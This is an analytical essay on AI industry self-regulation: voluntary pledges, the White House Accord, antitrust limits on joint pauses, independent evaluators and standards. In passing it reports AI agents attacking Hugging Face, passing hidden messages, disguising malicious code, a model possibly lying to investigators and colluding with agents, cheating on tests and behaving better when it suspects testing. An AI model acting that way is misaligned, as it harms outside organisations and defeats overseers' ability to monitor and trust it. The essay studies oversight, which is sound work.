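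In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets what safeguards a dangerous model needs, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can loosen its requirements, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

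Anthropic's original pledge to pause was the closest thing the industry had to a credible commitment, because it did not depend on what rivals did. Breaking it would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it. In February 2026 the company replaced the pledge with the conditional version and faced some criticism but no penalty. Because a company can amend a pledge like this itself, the pledge is better described as a statement of its present intentions.

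Such statements still have some value. A legislature can more easily require a practice that several companies have tried voluntarily, since nobody can claim that it is impossible.

The industry also has a standing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. According to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, its work includes a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary information-sharing arrangement between members, though it has published very few details of the arrangement. This is useful but falls far short of INPO's inspections. Some of the deepest cooperation has taken place outside the Forum. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

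### The calls to slow down

In late July 2026 more than a thousand people in the AI industry signed a letter asking the American government to help "deliberately pace the frontier". Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, takes the letter as a sign that the companies recognise their collective action problem. He also relays a warning that the public may hear "competitive pressure" as "we don't want to stop making money". Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so a slowdown could cost the signatories money, though less if it applied to rival companies too.

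Both leading companies had stopped some work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic had resumed most of that training by the time it disclosed the pause. Both companies were responding to particular failures, which a company would have commercial reasons to fix anyway.

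On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to slow the growth of capabilities until safety work could catch up. He immediately committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access, but left limits on development to later steps that would need the cooperation of other companies and governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

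All four executives had interests at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for responsibility could attract customers and make regulators more lenient. Anthropic had earlier called for a coordinated slowdown four days after filing confidentially for its listing on 1 June, according to a timeline by The Next Web. If Alberto is right that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling away from everyone else, Google and xAI had a different interest, because a slower race would give them more time to catch up.

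A commercial motive does not make a statement false, and the motives here were mixed. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell that week and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Martin calls the companies' situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but he describes two firms that will not slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, which is closer to an assurance problem. Companies can agree in public without giving anything up, so the replies to Amodei are weak evidence that Martin has described them correctly.

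### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the terms at length.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
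3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Trump called the document "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one was audited much more thoroughly than the other.

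The Accord also shows that it is unclear which companies make up the industry. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Only four of these six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft and Amazon are also Forum members, but according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting and did not sign.

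Nothing in the four layers requires anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That made the Accord easy to sign. Nvidia, which supplies chips, would have had much more to lose from a promise to train less. Signing also let the developers show they were acting while they faced calls for binding rules. Even so, the promise of an outside auditor could matter, because a company without one would be visibly breaking a commitment it had signed.

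### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic announced other measures alongside the six-week delay in pretraining on 30 November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had held back the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

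The restraint had limits. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and would recover part of the lost time. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if security had not progressed enough by January, so the decision to extend it stays with Anthropic.

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later, but did not announce a new delay. The company proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new level of capability. It also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

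As a first step towards a common measure, OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits the figure is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders cannot recalculate it, because it comes from OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's statement does not specify who would verify the limits or any penalty for exceeding them.

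| | Promised | Reported as done | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord's signatories, 29 September | Four layers of control, including an outside auditor | Signature; other measures vary by company | The text and the names |
| Anthropic, 30 November | The 14-day wait; a longer delay if needed | Six-week delay; staff moved; general release of new models held back | Whether a model is on sale, but not the planned dates or how staff spend their time |
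| OpenAI, 30 November | No new dated commitment; proposals for shared limits | September pause; perplexity figures published | That the figures exist, but not that they are right |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that the prospectus for the company's share sale, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed that Anthropic was delaying a new model "for more than a month". The critic treats this as evidence that the company was repackaging old news, but concedes that it makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk under securities law.

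Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its listing that month, so it had to reassure new shareholders as well as protect its image. It would also gain if the law imposed similar delays on its rivals. According to Tech Trenches, a major index was adding the stock at the close on the day of the announcement, which forced some funds to buy it and may explain part of the rise in its price. OpenAI had already paused at its own expense in September and would benefit if common standards made others do the same.

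Amodei does not claim that any of this is enough. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The events of 2026 support a modest version of the fourth premise. Companies did restrain themselves, sometimes to their own disadvantage, but each decided for itself when to start and stop, and no agreement between them obliged any of them to slow down.

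### When slowing down together is illegal

One reason for that is American antitrust law, which only partly meets another of Ostrom's eight conditions, that outside authorities let a group make its own rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, however good the reasons, including deals between competitors simply to fix prices or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

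How a court would classify a slowdown depends largely on its form.

- If one company slows down by its own decision, there is no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply.
- If several companies fund safety research together but set their own timetables, a court would probably apply the rule of reason.
- If they agree that no model may go on sale until it passes certain safety tests, the answer is less clear. The tests may help buyers, but they also delay products.
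- If they agree to limit how much computing power they train with, or to wait six months, the deal looks most like a restriction of output.

Good intentions may not make an agreement of the last kind legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

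Existing antitrust safe harbours protect only some kinds of cooperation between companies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, it also limits private damages to the actual loss instead of the usual triple amount. But the Act generally does not protect an agreement that stops a partner from doing other research, as a pacing agreement would. Companies can ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. They can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone down, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government.

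### Exemption or pretext

Felstead argues that the law should give companies clearer permission to cooperate. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter them, and general federal guidance on collaboration between competitors lapsed in 2024. Anthropic asked the government that year to say what safety coordination was allowed. The government has answered such questions quickly before. In April 2020 the Department of Justice told several medical suppliers that it would not challenge their joint efforts to distribute protective equipment during the pandemic.

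*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion has an economic basis. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and each new one makes its predecessors less valuable. If the leading companies agreed to train less often, they would all save money and could sell their existing models for longer, whether or not anyone became safer. Customers would get slower improvement and possibly higher prices, and outsiders might not be able to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

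Most of the cooperation that safety needs does not require a broad exemption, because companies can admit evaluators, publish their incidents and fund research together without agreeing to sell less. A joint limit on training is the hard case, and the sceptics' worry is a reason to attach conditions to it. Congress could allow only agreements that a public agency approves, publishes and can end. It could also keep the ban on discussing prices and require that new companies can join on equal terms. These conditions would remove most of a cartel's profit but take little from honest companies. If the companies lobbied for an exemption without them, Hanley and Rao's suspicion would seem much more plausible.

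### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a pause triggered by a particular discovery rather than a general slowdown. This arrangement is meant to reduce both the problem of trust and the legal one.

1. Developers have their most advanced models tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
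3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer investigates, secures the model and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model has reached a set safety threshold.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract among the developers, a shared auditor or law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor "particularly promising". Each developer would sign a separate contract with the same outside body, which would test everyone's models, tell the other developers when a model fails and decide when work may resume. The auditor would provide the monitoring that Ostrom's conditions require, and each company would know that its rivals faced the same tests.

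The scheme would fix the main weakness of the pauses in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each carried out something like the second step, but neither was obliged to stop because of what the other had found. Under the scheme, a serious enough failure at OpenAI would have required Anthropic to pause similar work, and the auditor would have decided when both could restart.

It could still fail in several ways. Nobody has settled how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar. If companies used different auditors, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause so it could catch up. A developer might also break its contract and pay the penalty if the model was worth more.

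The legal advantage is also uncertain. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that going through a third party could avoid some of the antitrust concerns. But American courts can treat separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement among competitors if each competitor signed on the understanding that the others would too. In a pausing scheme, that understanding is each developer's reason to sign. A developer that would sign whether or not its rivals did would face less legal risk, but it would also be willing to pause alone.

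## What non-profits can check

Nobody has set up a shared auditor of the kind Alaga and Schuett propose, but several non-profits already do parts of its work. They carry out independent verification, in which an outsider with no stake in the result examines a developer's models or safety claims. This verification takes four main forms.

| Form | Access it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
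| Testing a model | The model, ideally without its safeguards and with its reasoning visible | What the model can do, and how it behaved in the tests |
| Auditing a company's processes | Internal systems, records and staff | Whether safeguards exist, work and are in use |
| Reviewing a risk report | The full report and the evidence behind it | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion |
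| Scoring public documents | Only what anyone can read | What a company discloses, compared with its rivals |

In the first form, evaluators usually give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. What they can conclude depends heavily on which version of the model they get. The team that later became METR tested GPT-4 in 2023 but, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said it could not judge the model reliably without testing the final version and training it further itself. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the final version, another version without the usual guardrails, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR published.

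One success on a test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

Auditing a company's processes can reveal faults that no test of a model would show. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks of attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

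Non-profits can check whether the argument in a company's risk report supports its conclusion. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risk that AI would speed up AI research, which relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, though this does not mean the risk was high.

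### METR and its money

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Donors pay for nearly all of its work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in funding, and its *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to those companies' models.

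METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how it tested GPT-5 before release. An AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly. It concluded that this was unlikely, but caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal whether anything made METR's results misleading.

Since then METR has tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, reviewed all or part of four Anthropic risk reports, and stress-tested the internal monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The most scrutiny therefore goes to the two developers that have agreed to it.

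### The terms of the July investigation

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what "independent" can mean in practice. Wijk and colleagues set out the terms.

- **Scope.** OpenAI agreed seven questions with the investigators and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the agents' earlier use of hidden message boards in training and their later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.
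- **Access.** The first visit lasted two days. On the first two visits the investigators worked from about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They pointed out that these were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196, some of which they already had. They spoke in depth with nine researchers. They could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too.
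- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could say whether the redactions mattered. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
- **Payment.** METR took none, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

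The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

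According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR could do neither here. Even so, outsiders could check OpenAI's account of the attack against more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI supplied better data when they asked.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators stay at a developer instead of visiting for a few days. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because outsiders know too little about the risks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or make them leave.

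Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic describe most of the terms.

1. Anthropic chooses the evaluators and places each in one of three tiers. METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest.
2. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. Their METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.
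3. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without permission. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish.
4. No outside body appoints the evaluators, and no law requires Anthropic to keep them. It can decline to continue the arrangement, at some cost to its reputation.

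Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. METR fits Anthropic's description better than Accenture does. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

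OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether it would notice | They can publish what staff tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently |
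| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised employee-like access in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) thezvi adds that none of the four projects OpenAI has commissioned will check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. Both criticisms seem fair. The projects are useful, but they are too short and narrow to count as embedded evaluation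 in the full sense. One important protection for the evaluators is that the terms do not let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Developers have reasons for caution besides embarrassment. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers fear evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

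Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the remaining staff may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

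### Public scorecards

Non-profits can score companies' public documents without permission, so they can cover companies that give outsiders no access. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes one of the best-known scorecards. It collects evidence from public sources and a company questionnaire, and a panel of experts grades each company in six areas. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) include a question about whether outsiders tested a model before release. In response, OpenAI named the American and British safety institutes and three private groups.

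In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes in rank are weak evidence that companies respond to their grades, because a company's rank also depends on how the others do, and xAI's fall alone would have lifted Meta by one place.

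Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. Researchers check 100 indicators and give a company a point for each one it satisfies. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, cites Anthropic's help pages and technical documents to score what the company discloses about collecting data from the web.

The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, of December 2025, partly because that edition used new indicators and added less open companies. IBM scored 95 in it, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2024 edition offers the best evidence that a scorecard can change what companies do. While the researchers were preparing it, developers published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But companies can gain points by disclosing bad practices as well as good ones, and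 the researchers suspect that large developers care more about avoiding a very low score than about earning a high one.

### Levels of assurance

The phrase "independently audited" could describe a two-day visit or a year of unrestricted access. Miles Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors in 2019, later left OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that develops auditing methods. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

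Level 1 resembles today's better outside assessments, in which auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At higher levels, auditors use more internal evidence, examine the whole organisation more closely and rely less on the company's word. Level 4 means continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

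METR's six days at OpenAI best fit Level 1. People could also use a common scale to compare the audits that companies promised in the White House Accord.

### Why a check can work without a penalty

Trustworthy information can be enough to solve an assurance problem. In the example of companies A and B with a shared disaster, A does better by being careful if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. Suppose A thinks the chance is only 40 per cent, and an evaluator then examines B and passes it.

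If the evaluator passes every careful company and one in five of those that rush, a pass raises the chance that B is careful to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77 per cent. A should now be careful, even without the threat of a fine. If the evaluator passes four in five of the companies that rush, a pass raises the chance to only 45 per cent, and A should still rush. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often careless companies fail.

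In a strict collective action problem, information alone is not enough, but it could still help those who can penalize AI developers, such as recruits, insurers, large customers and courts.

### Who should pay the auditor

Economists have measured how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have a yearly pollution audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

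Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency measured pollution again at a sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59 per cent. So 93 per cent of plants passed, but only 41 per cent complied. Even if every compliant plant passed, knowing that a plant had passed raised the chance that it was compliant only from 41 to 44 per cent.

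Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, a pass would have meant about an 80 per cent chance of compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

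The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The state could also punish the plants, which is probably one reason they polluted less. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to get truthful reports than about what those reports achieve without a regulator.

METR's donors play a role similar to Gujarat's central pool, since the developer does not pay the fee. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, so an evaluator that refuses payment and relies on donations can still feel pressure to please the developer in order to be invited back. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from admitting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

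Random assignment would reduce that pressure, but it is difficult now because few groups have the skills and security to work inside a frontier developer. Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. For example, a second group could reread a sample of the same transcripts.

Experience in accounting is a reason to take the open letter's warning about commercial ties seriously. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Nobody can prove that the other fees caused Andersen's failure, but American law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit.

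Staff ties are harder to avoid. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Brundage both worked at OpenAI. Experience inside a developer is useful to anyone examining one, so a ban on former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. American accounting law has a narrower rule that could be adapted. If a member of an audit team takes a senior financial job at a client, the accounting firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.

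### Tests that models recognise, and failures that tests miss

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one set of automated checks. Evaluators can look for such suspicions by reading the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5. This works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research into how far models can control what appears in their reasoning. Evaluators can also examine records of ordinary use, when the model has less reason to suspect a test, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

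Evaluators on short visits also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who observes 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs. A small non-profit may struggle to run that many, but a developer may already have them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the July attack. Access to records on this scale is the best argument for METR's new assessment at OpenAI. The assessment covers only one training run, but that run is OpenAI's largest, and METR can search records it could not have produced itself.

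Even expert evaluators with plenty of time may not be able to predict what a model will do outside their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's particular settings.

### When a company ignores the findings

Evaluators can recommend changes but cannot require them, as OpenAI's release of Astra showed. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has acted on a finding. When METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, they gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this. Agreements for this kind of testing should normally include a second visit to check the repairs.

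Publicity can make a finding harder to ignore, though this may take time. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the exhaust from diesel cars on the road. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The company had programmed its cars to recognise a laboratory test and pollute less during it. For more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve the next year's diesel models for sale.

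## What standards bodies can settle

The researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars had an agreed way of measuring nitrogen oxides and a legal limit to compare the results with. People who test AI models often have neither. Two developers may test for the same danger using different definitions, questions and settings, and nobody may have decided what result would be too dangerous. Standards bodies exist to settle such questions. They are better at getting companies to measure something the same way than at getting them to pay for improving it.

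A technical standard sets out rules or specifications for repeated use, and a recognised body approves it once the body's members broadly agree. Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard, whereas a law binds everyone it covers. A benchmark is a test that produces a score, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and has no pass mark unless somebody adds one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains rules much like those in a standard, but it is a company policy that Anthropic can rewrite by itself.

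### Terms, interfaces and levels of care

| Job of the standard | Example | What a company loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms and measurements | ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for AI | Others cannot compare its figures with anyone else's |
| Common interfaces | The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools | Its products do not work with other companies' products |
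| Minimum levels of care | EN 304 223, on the cybersecurity of AI systems | Often nothing, unless a law or a customer demands it |

The first two jobs are mostly a matter of agreeing on a convention. Suppose companies A and B each have a preferred way of counting safety incidents. If both use A's, A gains 3 and B gains 2. If both use B's, A gains 2 and B gains 3. If they use different ones, neither gains anything. They may argue about which to adopt, but once they have agreed, a company that switches alone loses its own gain.

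The Model Context Protocol spread in this way, without any law requiring it. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced within about five months that they would support it, because a tool built to the protocol can work with everyone's models. But companies can agree on a convention that is convenient for all of them and still unsafe. The protocol's first version had no standard way to check whether someone was authorised to use a tool, and its developers added one only in March 2025.

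Setting a minimum level of care means deciding who bears the costs. When companies can gain by rushing, publishing a standard does not remove that gain. There must also be consequences for ignoring the standard, such as fines, customers who buy elsewhere, or court findings of negligence. American engineers published a common code for steam boilers in 1915, after a series of deadly explosions, and states and cities then wrote it into law and sent inspectors to enforce it.

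Standards often combine these jobs. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, EN 304 223 sets minimum measures against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from. It organises these measures by the stages of a system's life already defined in ISO/IEC 22989. Somebody also has to check reported measurements when a bad figure has consequences, because a company may accept a common definition of an incident and still leave out the embarrassing ones.

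### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts and cast the votes. A standard normally passes through these stages.

1. A member proposes a standard. The committee takes it on if two thirds of the members voting agree and enough of them offer experts.
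2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies comment on the draft, and the experts revise it until there is broad agreement.
4. At the enquiry stage, national bodies vote on the revised draft. It passes if two thirds of the active members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. National bodies vote again on the final text. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
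6. ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies.

Developing an ISO standard often takes about three years. Each national body that takes an active part, which ISO calls a "P-member", has one vote whatever the size of its country. The experts who draft the standard are mostly company employees, consultants, academics and officials. ISO does not pay them, so their employers generally cover their time and travel. A large company can spare several people for years of meetings, while a charity may struggle to send one. National bodies are funded by membership fees, sales of standards and, in some countries, public money.

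Europe has a similar process, run for AI by two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are 34 national bodies. The European Union also pays some of the groups that would otherwise be absent. In 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its annual grants averaged €1.37 million for a consumer group, €1.65 million for one representing small businesses, €833,000 for an environmental coalition and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation. The grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover standards of every kind.

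### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. To comply, a company must do the following.

1. Its leaders adopt a policy on AI and give particular people responsibility for carrying it out.
2. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society.
3. It chooses safeguards, compares them with a list of 38 in an annex, and justifies any that it leaves out.
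4. It monitors the results, audits itself, and has senior managers review the findings.
5. It corrects what has gone wrong.

Companies are certified by certification bodies they hire, not by ISO itself. The auditors read a company's documents, then use interviews and samples of records to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as under Gujarat's old system of pollution audits, though accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. A certificate may cover only some of a company's products.

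The certificate gives customers evidence that the company has a procedure for managing risk and follows it. The auditor does not test whether a model is safe. The company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, so it can accept too much and still pass.

A sound procedure can also lead to a bad decision. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert but let the test continue. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 could check that such an alert existed, that someone was responsible for answering it and that the company kept a record, but the standard has no rule for when to stop a test. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard, and its models later hacked three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic may still have complied with the standard, which has no technical specification for isolating a model under test.

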